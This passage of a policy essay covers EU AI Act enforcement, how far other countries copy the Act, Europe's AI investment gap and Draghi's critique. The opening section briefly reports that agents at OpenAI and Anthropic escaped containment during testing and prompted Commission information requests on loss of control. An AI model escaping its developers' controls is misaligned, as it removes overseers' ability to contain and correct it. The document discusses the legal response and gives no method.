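The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their heavier duties. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's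 *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

EUalive reports that the first requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, but those two cases only became public in October. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the summer's hacking incidents. The same day, Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, spoke to the AI Act's scientific panel at a special meeting on loss of control. Five days later in Dublin, she said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026), but she did not name any company. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

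Constantin reports that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because the agents escaped during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Article 55 also requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among those risks. The Commission has a reasonable case that the Act applies, but an accidental escape from a laboratory is an odd example of a real-world test, and the exemption would mean very little if it covered only tests in which nothing went wrong.

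The outcome matters well beyond these two companies. If the Commission wins, European law will influence how developers contain their models inside Californian laboratories. Developers are unlikely to build a second laboratory for models they plan to sell in Europe, so this would be an unusually pure example of the Brussels effect. If the lawyers are right, a developer could be careless during testing and still sell the finished model to Europeans, as long as it met its duties from then on.

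Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks the EU cannot win this kind of contest. Leicht argues that European technology rules used to reach American companies because few people in Washington cared about them, but that AI is now a matter of national strategy there. This makes enforcement against a leading developer politically fragile, so Leicht thinks countries without such developers should regulate how people use AI instead. The 2026 requests are some evidence against this view, since the Commission did use its powers on American companies. But Washington has little reason to object to a request for information, and a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be a much stronger test of Leicht's claim.

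### Who has copied the AI Act?

Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on this question. They studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, a group that includes the EU and excludes the United States and China. They read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills as they stood on 30 July 2026, and recorded each provision in four areas: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and serious incident reporting. They also recorded confirmed gaps, which many AI policy trackers omit.

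Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had provisions in all four, but only five had more than one provision in each area. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

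The percentages need careful reading because a count of provisions gives a major duty the same weight as a minor clause, and a country that publishes a lot of guidance will have a lower binding share. The study is also a draft, and similar wording would not prove that anyone copied the EU. But two years after the AI Act entered into force, no other jurisdiction in the sample had adopted its central duty for the most powerful models, which is to evaluate them. That finding doesn't depend on any of these caveats, and it is the study's strongest evidence against a *de jure* effect.

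Countries have taken more from the rest of the law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that includes hiring and loan decisions, much like the EU's high-risk category, but its fines are far smaller. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with risk levels in December 2024. Schwab and colleagues write that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in their sample, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Japan's 2025 law, by contrast, promotes AI and contains no penalties.

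California regulates frontier developers directly, but its threshold and categories differ from the EU's. Its Senate Bill 53 of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The bill's duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others that found no direct counterpart to either category in EU law. Developers therefore cannot assume that California requires the same incident reports as the EU.

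### Cooperation with Washington

Csernatoni called transatlantic cooperation on trustworthy AI essential, and in early 2024 she had some reason for optimism. The EU and the United States had worked on a voluntary code of conduct through their Trade and Technology Council, and the G7 had adopted such a code in October 2023. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and his administration had just appointed a director for a new AI Safety Institute.

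Much of this American side is gone. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and his administration renamed the institute that June, dropping the word "safety". According to EUalive's contributors, the US government now wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state AI laws. The EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chips and infrastructure, in June 2026, but the coalition's American architects speak of "philosophical differences" with Brussels over regulating AI. The EU and the US both still belong to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI.

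The EU and the United States therefore cooperate more on supply chains than on rules. Csernatoni had warned against framing the partnership mainly as a way to counter China, because many Europeans did not share Washington's sense of urgency, but a chip coalition is hard to separate from the rivalry with China. The EU has been able to question American companies without Washington's help, but it has not been able to build a common standard. Cooperation does seem essential for that, as she thought, though the AI Office could take its first steps without it.

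### Signs of a Brussels effect

The best evidence of a *de facto* effect would be a developer that changes its practice worldwide because of the AI Act, when neither its own interests nor another law required the change. Such evidence is hard to find. Many developers tested their models for dangerous capabilities before the EU asked them to, and may have continued without being asked. The published summaries of training content are also ambiguous evidence, because a Californian law with a similar duty took effect in January 2026. A better test would come if the AI Office demanded a new safety measure from one company. If the company's customers in the United States and India soon got the same measure, it would be fairly clear that the EU's demand was the cause.

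It would be evidence against the Brussels effect if a developer offered a less safe model outside Europe, regularly released its best models in Europe months later than elsewhere, or gave careful documentation to the AI Office and none to anyone else. High-risk systems such as hiring tools can't be used to test the effect before December 2027, because the EU duties that companies might extend to other countries don't apply to these systems until then.

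In Schwab and colleagues' sample, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to carry out evaluations, so the baseline for the *de jure* effect is zero. That number will rise if Brazil, Kenya or another country passes such a requirement and borrows the EU's definitions. If it is still zero when the high-risk rules apply in full in August 2028, other governments will have had four years to copy the AI Act's most distinctive rule and will have chosen not to.

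## Does Europe have to choose between regulating AI and building it?

In the chapter "To Innovate or to Regulate? That Is the Misleading Question", Csernatoni says the choice is misleading because she thinks clear rules make people trust AI, which makes them more willing to use it. In her view, Europe's AI industry lags because it has too little capital and too few large technology companies.

Csernatoni is less certain in the chapter than its heading suggests. She says the EU has to balance innovation against strong rules, and she doubts whether the two "can be easily married". She then calls them complementary, but offers no evidence that an earlier European law increased trust or that trust increased use.

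Even if Csernatoni is right that regulation increases trust in AI, her argument is about using AI, not building it. A German hospital that trusts AI more because of the AI Act may well buy an American system. European developers would gain some customers from greater trust, but they would still need money, chips and engineers.

### The investment gap as it looked in 2024

By Csernatoni's figures, private investors put $47.4 billion into AI in the United States in 2022 and $13.4 billion in China. For the EU, she cites an estimate by AI Watch, a European Commission monitoring service, that investment was between €13 billion and €16 billion in 2020. The United States spent nearly twice as much in total and 2.7 times as much per head. The gap per head is larger because the EU had about 447 million people and the United States about 331 million.

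The EU's target for AI investment was €20 billion a year by 2030. This was not very ambitious. Annual growth of 2 to 4 percent would have been enough to reach it, and EU investment grew by about 24 percent even in 2020, during the pandemic. The United States was also already spending more than the EU's target.

Csernatoni also lists EU programmes, such as €1.5 billion for AI from Horizon 2020 in 2018–2020 and €2.5 billion from the Digital Europe Programme for 2021–2027. These sums are not comparable to the $47.4 billion, which is American private investment in a single year and excludes public research. The EU sums come only from the EU budget, are spread over several years, and exclude spending by national governments and private investors. AI Watch's estimates allow a much fairer comparison, although they predate ChatGPT.

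The gap is far wider in venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. According to *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI in 2023, compared with $15 billion for China and $68 billion for the United States.

### The case against the rules

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case against Europe's digital rules in *The future of European competitiveness*, six months after Csernatoni's first paper came out. The Commission had asked him to explain why the EU economy was falling behind. Draghi (2024) counts around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Many of the laws tell companies in advance how to behave, to prevent harm that may never occur. He gives the example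 of the AI Act's extra duties for models above a threshold of computing power, which some leading models had already passed.

Draghi worries most that large companies, which are often not European, can afford to comply with EU rules, while a young company may decide not to operate in the EU at all. ANSA (2024) noted that his sharpest criticism was of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Euronews (2025) reported that in September 2025 he said the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent compared with American ones, and that he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules.

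ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, goes further in *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024). It recommends repealing the AI Act and starting again with narrower rules, and points out that the American start-up Scale AI chose London for a headquarters and avoided the EU. One company's choice is weak evidence, though, since London has plenty of other attractions.

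Raposo makes more specific criticisms of the AI Act. Its technical standards are supposed to work for hospitals, schools and the police, although a standard that suits one of them may be nearly useless to another. Some products need assessments under several laws, and few assessment bodies are qualified to do them all. The EU also offers "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. A company that joins one in good faith avoids fines but remains liable for any harm it causes, so Raposo expects few companies to join.

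The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but left most of these problems in place. Raposo writes that a start-up unsure which assessment it needs may still be unsure by the new deadline. This is a serious problem for Csernatoni's argument, because she claims only that *clear* rules build trust. Raposo doesn't object to all rules, though, and praises the new ban on non-consensual intimate images because it deals with a specific problem.

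Her description of the Omnibus as mostly cosmetic is too sweeping. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, explain that it took machinery and its AI safety components out of the rules that apply directly to high-risk systems. This affects makers of forklifts with automatic braking, for example. The Commission has until August 2028 to write replacement safeguards into machinery law. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticises the Omnibus as deregulation presented as simplification. Csernatoni's description and AlgorithmWatch's can both be right, since the Omnibus removed duties for some manufacturers but only delayed them for most makers of hiring or credit software.

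### Csernatoni on deregulation

Csernatoni discussed Draghi's report in her paper of May 2025. By then the Commission had dropped a planned directive on AI liability, which would have let people harmed by AI prove less about how the system had caused the harm. Csernatoni took this as a sign that the EU was giving up safeguards without dealing with the underfunding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure that really hold it back. She notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has 2 percent.

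She also rejects the idea that light regulation explains American success. The US government paid for much of the early work on the internet and GPS, and private investors arrived only after the state had taken the biggest risks. This history is sound, but it is a poor guide to the current boom, since her own example of American AI spending, Stargate, is a $500 billion data centre venture without direct public funding.

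Csernatoni wants the EU to use public money to draw in venture capital, build its own digital infrastructure, and adopt a common framework for dual-use AI, meaning systems with both civilian and military uses. The framework would define levels of risk, set criteria for when a civilian system has a potential military use, and align export controls and checks on buyers across the member states. This would add regulation, but it could also help companies that build AI, because a start-up selling drone software in five countries would no longer have to deal with a separate classification in each.

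The 2025 paper concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors, and that some start-ups choose less ambitious projects or move away. This fits Csernatoni's earlier argument that stories about AI have effects even when they are false. The AI Act can therefore hurt Europe even if complying with it is cheap. Simplifying the law might be worthwhile as a signal to investors, although European leaders who keep complaining about overregulation may be making that reputation worse.

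Csernatoni is less fair to Draghi when she writes that he traces Europe's problems largely to inconsistent and restrictive regulation. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he attributes the American lead in AI mainly to the size of the cloud companies, their partnerships with firms such as OpenAI, and the supply of venture capital. Much of this agrees with Csernatoni's own analysis.

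### Rules, capital or a divided market?

The AI Act cannot have caused the gap that Csernatoni described in 2024, because it was not yet law. Between 2015 and 2022, the United States received 40 percent of the world's venture capital and similar outside investment in AI, while Europe received 12 percent. Draghi dates the broader productivity gap to the mid-1990s, when Europe missed the first wave of internet companies. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, could have contributed to the more recent part of the gap, and the AI Act may still widen it.

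The expected savings from changing the rules are also far smaller than the EU's investment gap. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Commission's pitch that its whole Digital Omnibus package, which covers privacy and data law as well as AI, would save businesses €5 billion by 2029. Draghi puts the investment gap at around €800 billion a year, according to a summary by the CER, a think tank. Spread over three years, the savings would come to about 0.2 percent of that gap. The comparison is rough, since the €800 billion covers the entire economy and the savings leave out any products that companies never built because of the rules. But those products would have to be worth a great deal to bring the two sums close.

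Draghi's figure for the GDPR gives a similar impression. If data made up a tenth of a company's costs, paying 20 percent more for data would raise its total costs by 2 percent. That is a real disadvantage, but hardly enough to explain an eightfold difference in venture capital.

A shortage of capital is also only part of the explanation. Draghi thinks European companies raise less venture capital partly because they have less room to grow, and so less use for the money. A company that expands soon has to deal with another country's legal system, and the supposed single market has 27 insolvency regimes and tax systems (Irish Times, 2026). The most promising companies can usually find foreign investors, but many leave. Of the 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. If they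 lacked only money, more of them could have taken American investment and stayed.

The choice between regulating and innovating is confusing because these national differences are also rules, and removing them would take more EU law. Draghi proposed a European legal status for innovative companies, with common rules on company law and insolvency and some on tax and employment. But governments have been unable to agree on harmonising their national rules, according to The Irish Times. Weakening the AI Act would not help them agree.

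Adoption figures give little support to the trust argument. In 2023, 30 percent of large EU businesses had adopted AI, but only 7 percent of small and medium-sized ones had. A difference in trust seems unlikely to explain this gap. Draghi's explanation is more plausible. Large companies can spread the fixed costs over more revenue, and they have more data and more skilled managers. Trust may still matter for some uses, such as medicine, where a mistake can do serious harm.

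The price of energy is a further problem that has little to do with AI law. Electricity in Europe can cost two to three times as much as in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so every extra five cents per kilowatt-hour adds about €440 million to its annual bill.

None of this is a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the AI Act has been a small part of the problem so far. Csernatoni is probably right that Europe does not have to choose. Her reason is that rules build the trust an industry needs, but a much better-supported reason is that most of the obstacles to building AI in Europe would remain if the EU repealed the Act. The Act could still be a serious burden for a small company whose only product is high-risk, and Raposo's criticisms matter most for companies like that.

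### The gap in 2026

Europe was still far behind two and a half years after Csernatoni's first paper. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reportedly counted 50 notable new AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 2 from Europe. Draghi put the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity below 5 percent in a September 2026 letter to the Financial Times, which EUalive's *Draghi* summarises.

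| Measure | EU or Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global funding for AI start-ups (Draghi, 2024) | 6% | 61% | 17% |
| AI venture capital in 2023 (Csernatoni) | $8 billion | $68 billion | $15 billion |
| Notable models in 2025 (AI Index, as reported) | 2 | 50 | 30 |
| AI computing capacity in 2026 (EUalive) | under 5% | about 75% | not given |

A count of notable models doesn't measure how many people use each one, and it leaves out companies that build products on other companies' models. Europe does better at building such products. In his 2024 report, Draghi credited it with about 17 percent of worldwide activity in AI services and 22 percent in autonomous robotics.

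The EU has announced much larger sums than those Csernatoni listed in 2024. Its joint supercomputing programme had a budget of €7 billion for 2021–2027, according to Bruegel (2024), a Brussels economics think tank. At a Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced €8 billion for AI factories, which give start-ups access to supercomputers, and €50 billion for an investment initiative, InvestAI. The Commission hoped private pledges would bring InvestAI to €200 billion. Because these announcements mix public money with private promises, they are better evidence of what the EU intends than of what it has spent.

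The next step is the gigafactory, a much larger computing centre for training advanced models. In early 2025 von der Leyen compared the plan to CERN, the European physics laboratory that brought together many of the world's leading scientists. Csernatoni expects such public projects to benefit society more widely than private ones, but she concedes that Stargate's $500 billion is far more than Europe is spending.

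The data centres may need committed customers as well as money. In his letter, Draghi warns that investors will not pay for gigawatts of computing power unless customers sign multi-year contracts, and European demand is scattered across millions of firms. He wants large companies to buy together, as ASML, Capgemini and Amadeus have agreed to do from the French developer Mistral, with the aim of reaching one gigawatt by 2030.

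### How much sovereignty is worth paying for?

Csernatoni warned in 2024 that the EU's pursuit of technological sovereignty could lead it into a "protectionist trap". A government that shuts out foreign suppliers may leave its own companies with worse and more expensive tools. A year later she was more worried about dependence. She cited the news that Washington was willing to use its control over Starlink, the satellite network, to pressure Ukraine, and she backed EuroStack, a plan for European capacity in everything from chips to cloud services. A study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung she cites estimates that complete independence would cost €300 billion over ten years.

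Draghi argues in his 2024 report that it is too late to build challengers to the big American cloud companies, and that trying would take money from sectors where Europe has better prospects. He would keep European control only over encryption and other sensitive services, and buy the rest on an open transatlantic market. This is also the cheaper way to reduce the risk of blackmail, because a foreign supplier has the most leverage over services that a government cannot do without for even a few days.

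The Commission tried to draw such a line in June 2026 with its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would steer sensitive public-sector work away from providers tied to countries outside the EU. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* objects that this could deprive Europe of the best American AI in cybersecurity, intelligence and defence, where quality matters most. ICLE is a US research centre with a free-market outlook, but the objection is a good one, because inferior software also makes an intelligence service less sovereign. But a sudden cut-off would also do the most damage in these services, so the answer depends on how much worse the European product is and how likely a cut-off seems.

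Twenty days after proposing that law, the EU joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains. ICLE sees some tension between the two steps. They are compatible if sovereignty only means having a real choice of suppliers, but much harder to reconcile if it means Europeans must build everything themselves.

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, advises the EU not to imitate the "digital empires" of the United States and China. It argues that AI is worth more to Europe as an input to the rest of the economy than as an industry to dominate. It therefore recommends that the EU work with countries such as Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and use competition law to keep a few companies from controlling the market. CERRE names Amazon and Microsoft among the members that supported the project. Both would benefit if Europe gave up on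 replacing their cloud services, but they have little reason to welcome tougher competition law.

National politics makes the more ambitious versions even harder. In *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (2025), an interview with her colleague Sinan Ülgen, Csernatoni says that governments often prefer to support their own technology firms, while smaller countries fear that EU plans will favour the big ones. A European champion could also use its power much as an American one does. Draghi wants joint buyers to split their orders among several suppliers for this reason, and Csernatoni wants the public to share in the returns when it has paid for the risk.

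### Using the delay as an experiment

The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 gives researchers a chance to test whether the rules hold back European start-ups. They could compare start-ups that make high-risk software, such as hiring tools, with start-ups whose products face no new duties, before and after that date. A shortage of capital should hurt both groups about equally. If the first group falls behind the second once the rules apply, and no similar gap appears in the United States, the rules are the likely cause. Researchers would have to start the comparison well before 2027, because investors may avoid high-risk products as soon as they expect the duties.

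The same date allows a test of Csernatoni's claim about trust. If she is right, hospitals, banks and employers should buy high-risk systems faster once the law's requirements apply, and should cite those requirements as a reason when surveyed. Her claim would have further support if some of the new orders went to European developers.

The gigafactories will provide evidence on whether a lack of capital has held back European AI. If they open and European developers fill them, that will suggest computing power was scarce and public money helped. If much of the capacity stands idle, Draghi's explanation, that demand is weak and scattered, will look more plausible. If governments ever agree on a single legal status for young companies, researchers can check whether fewer of these companies move to the United States while the AI Act stays the same.
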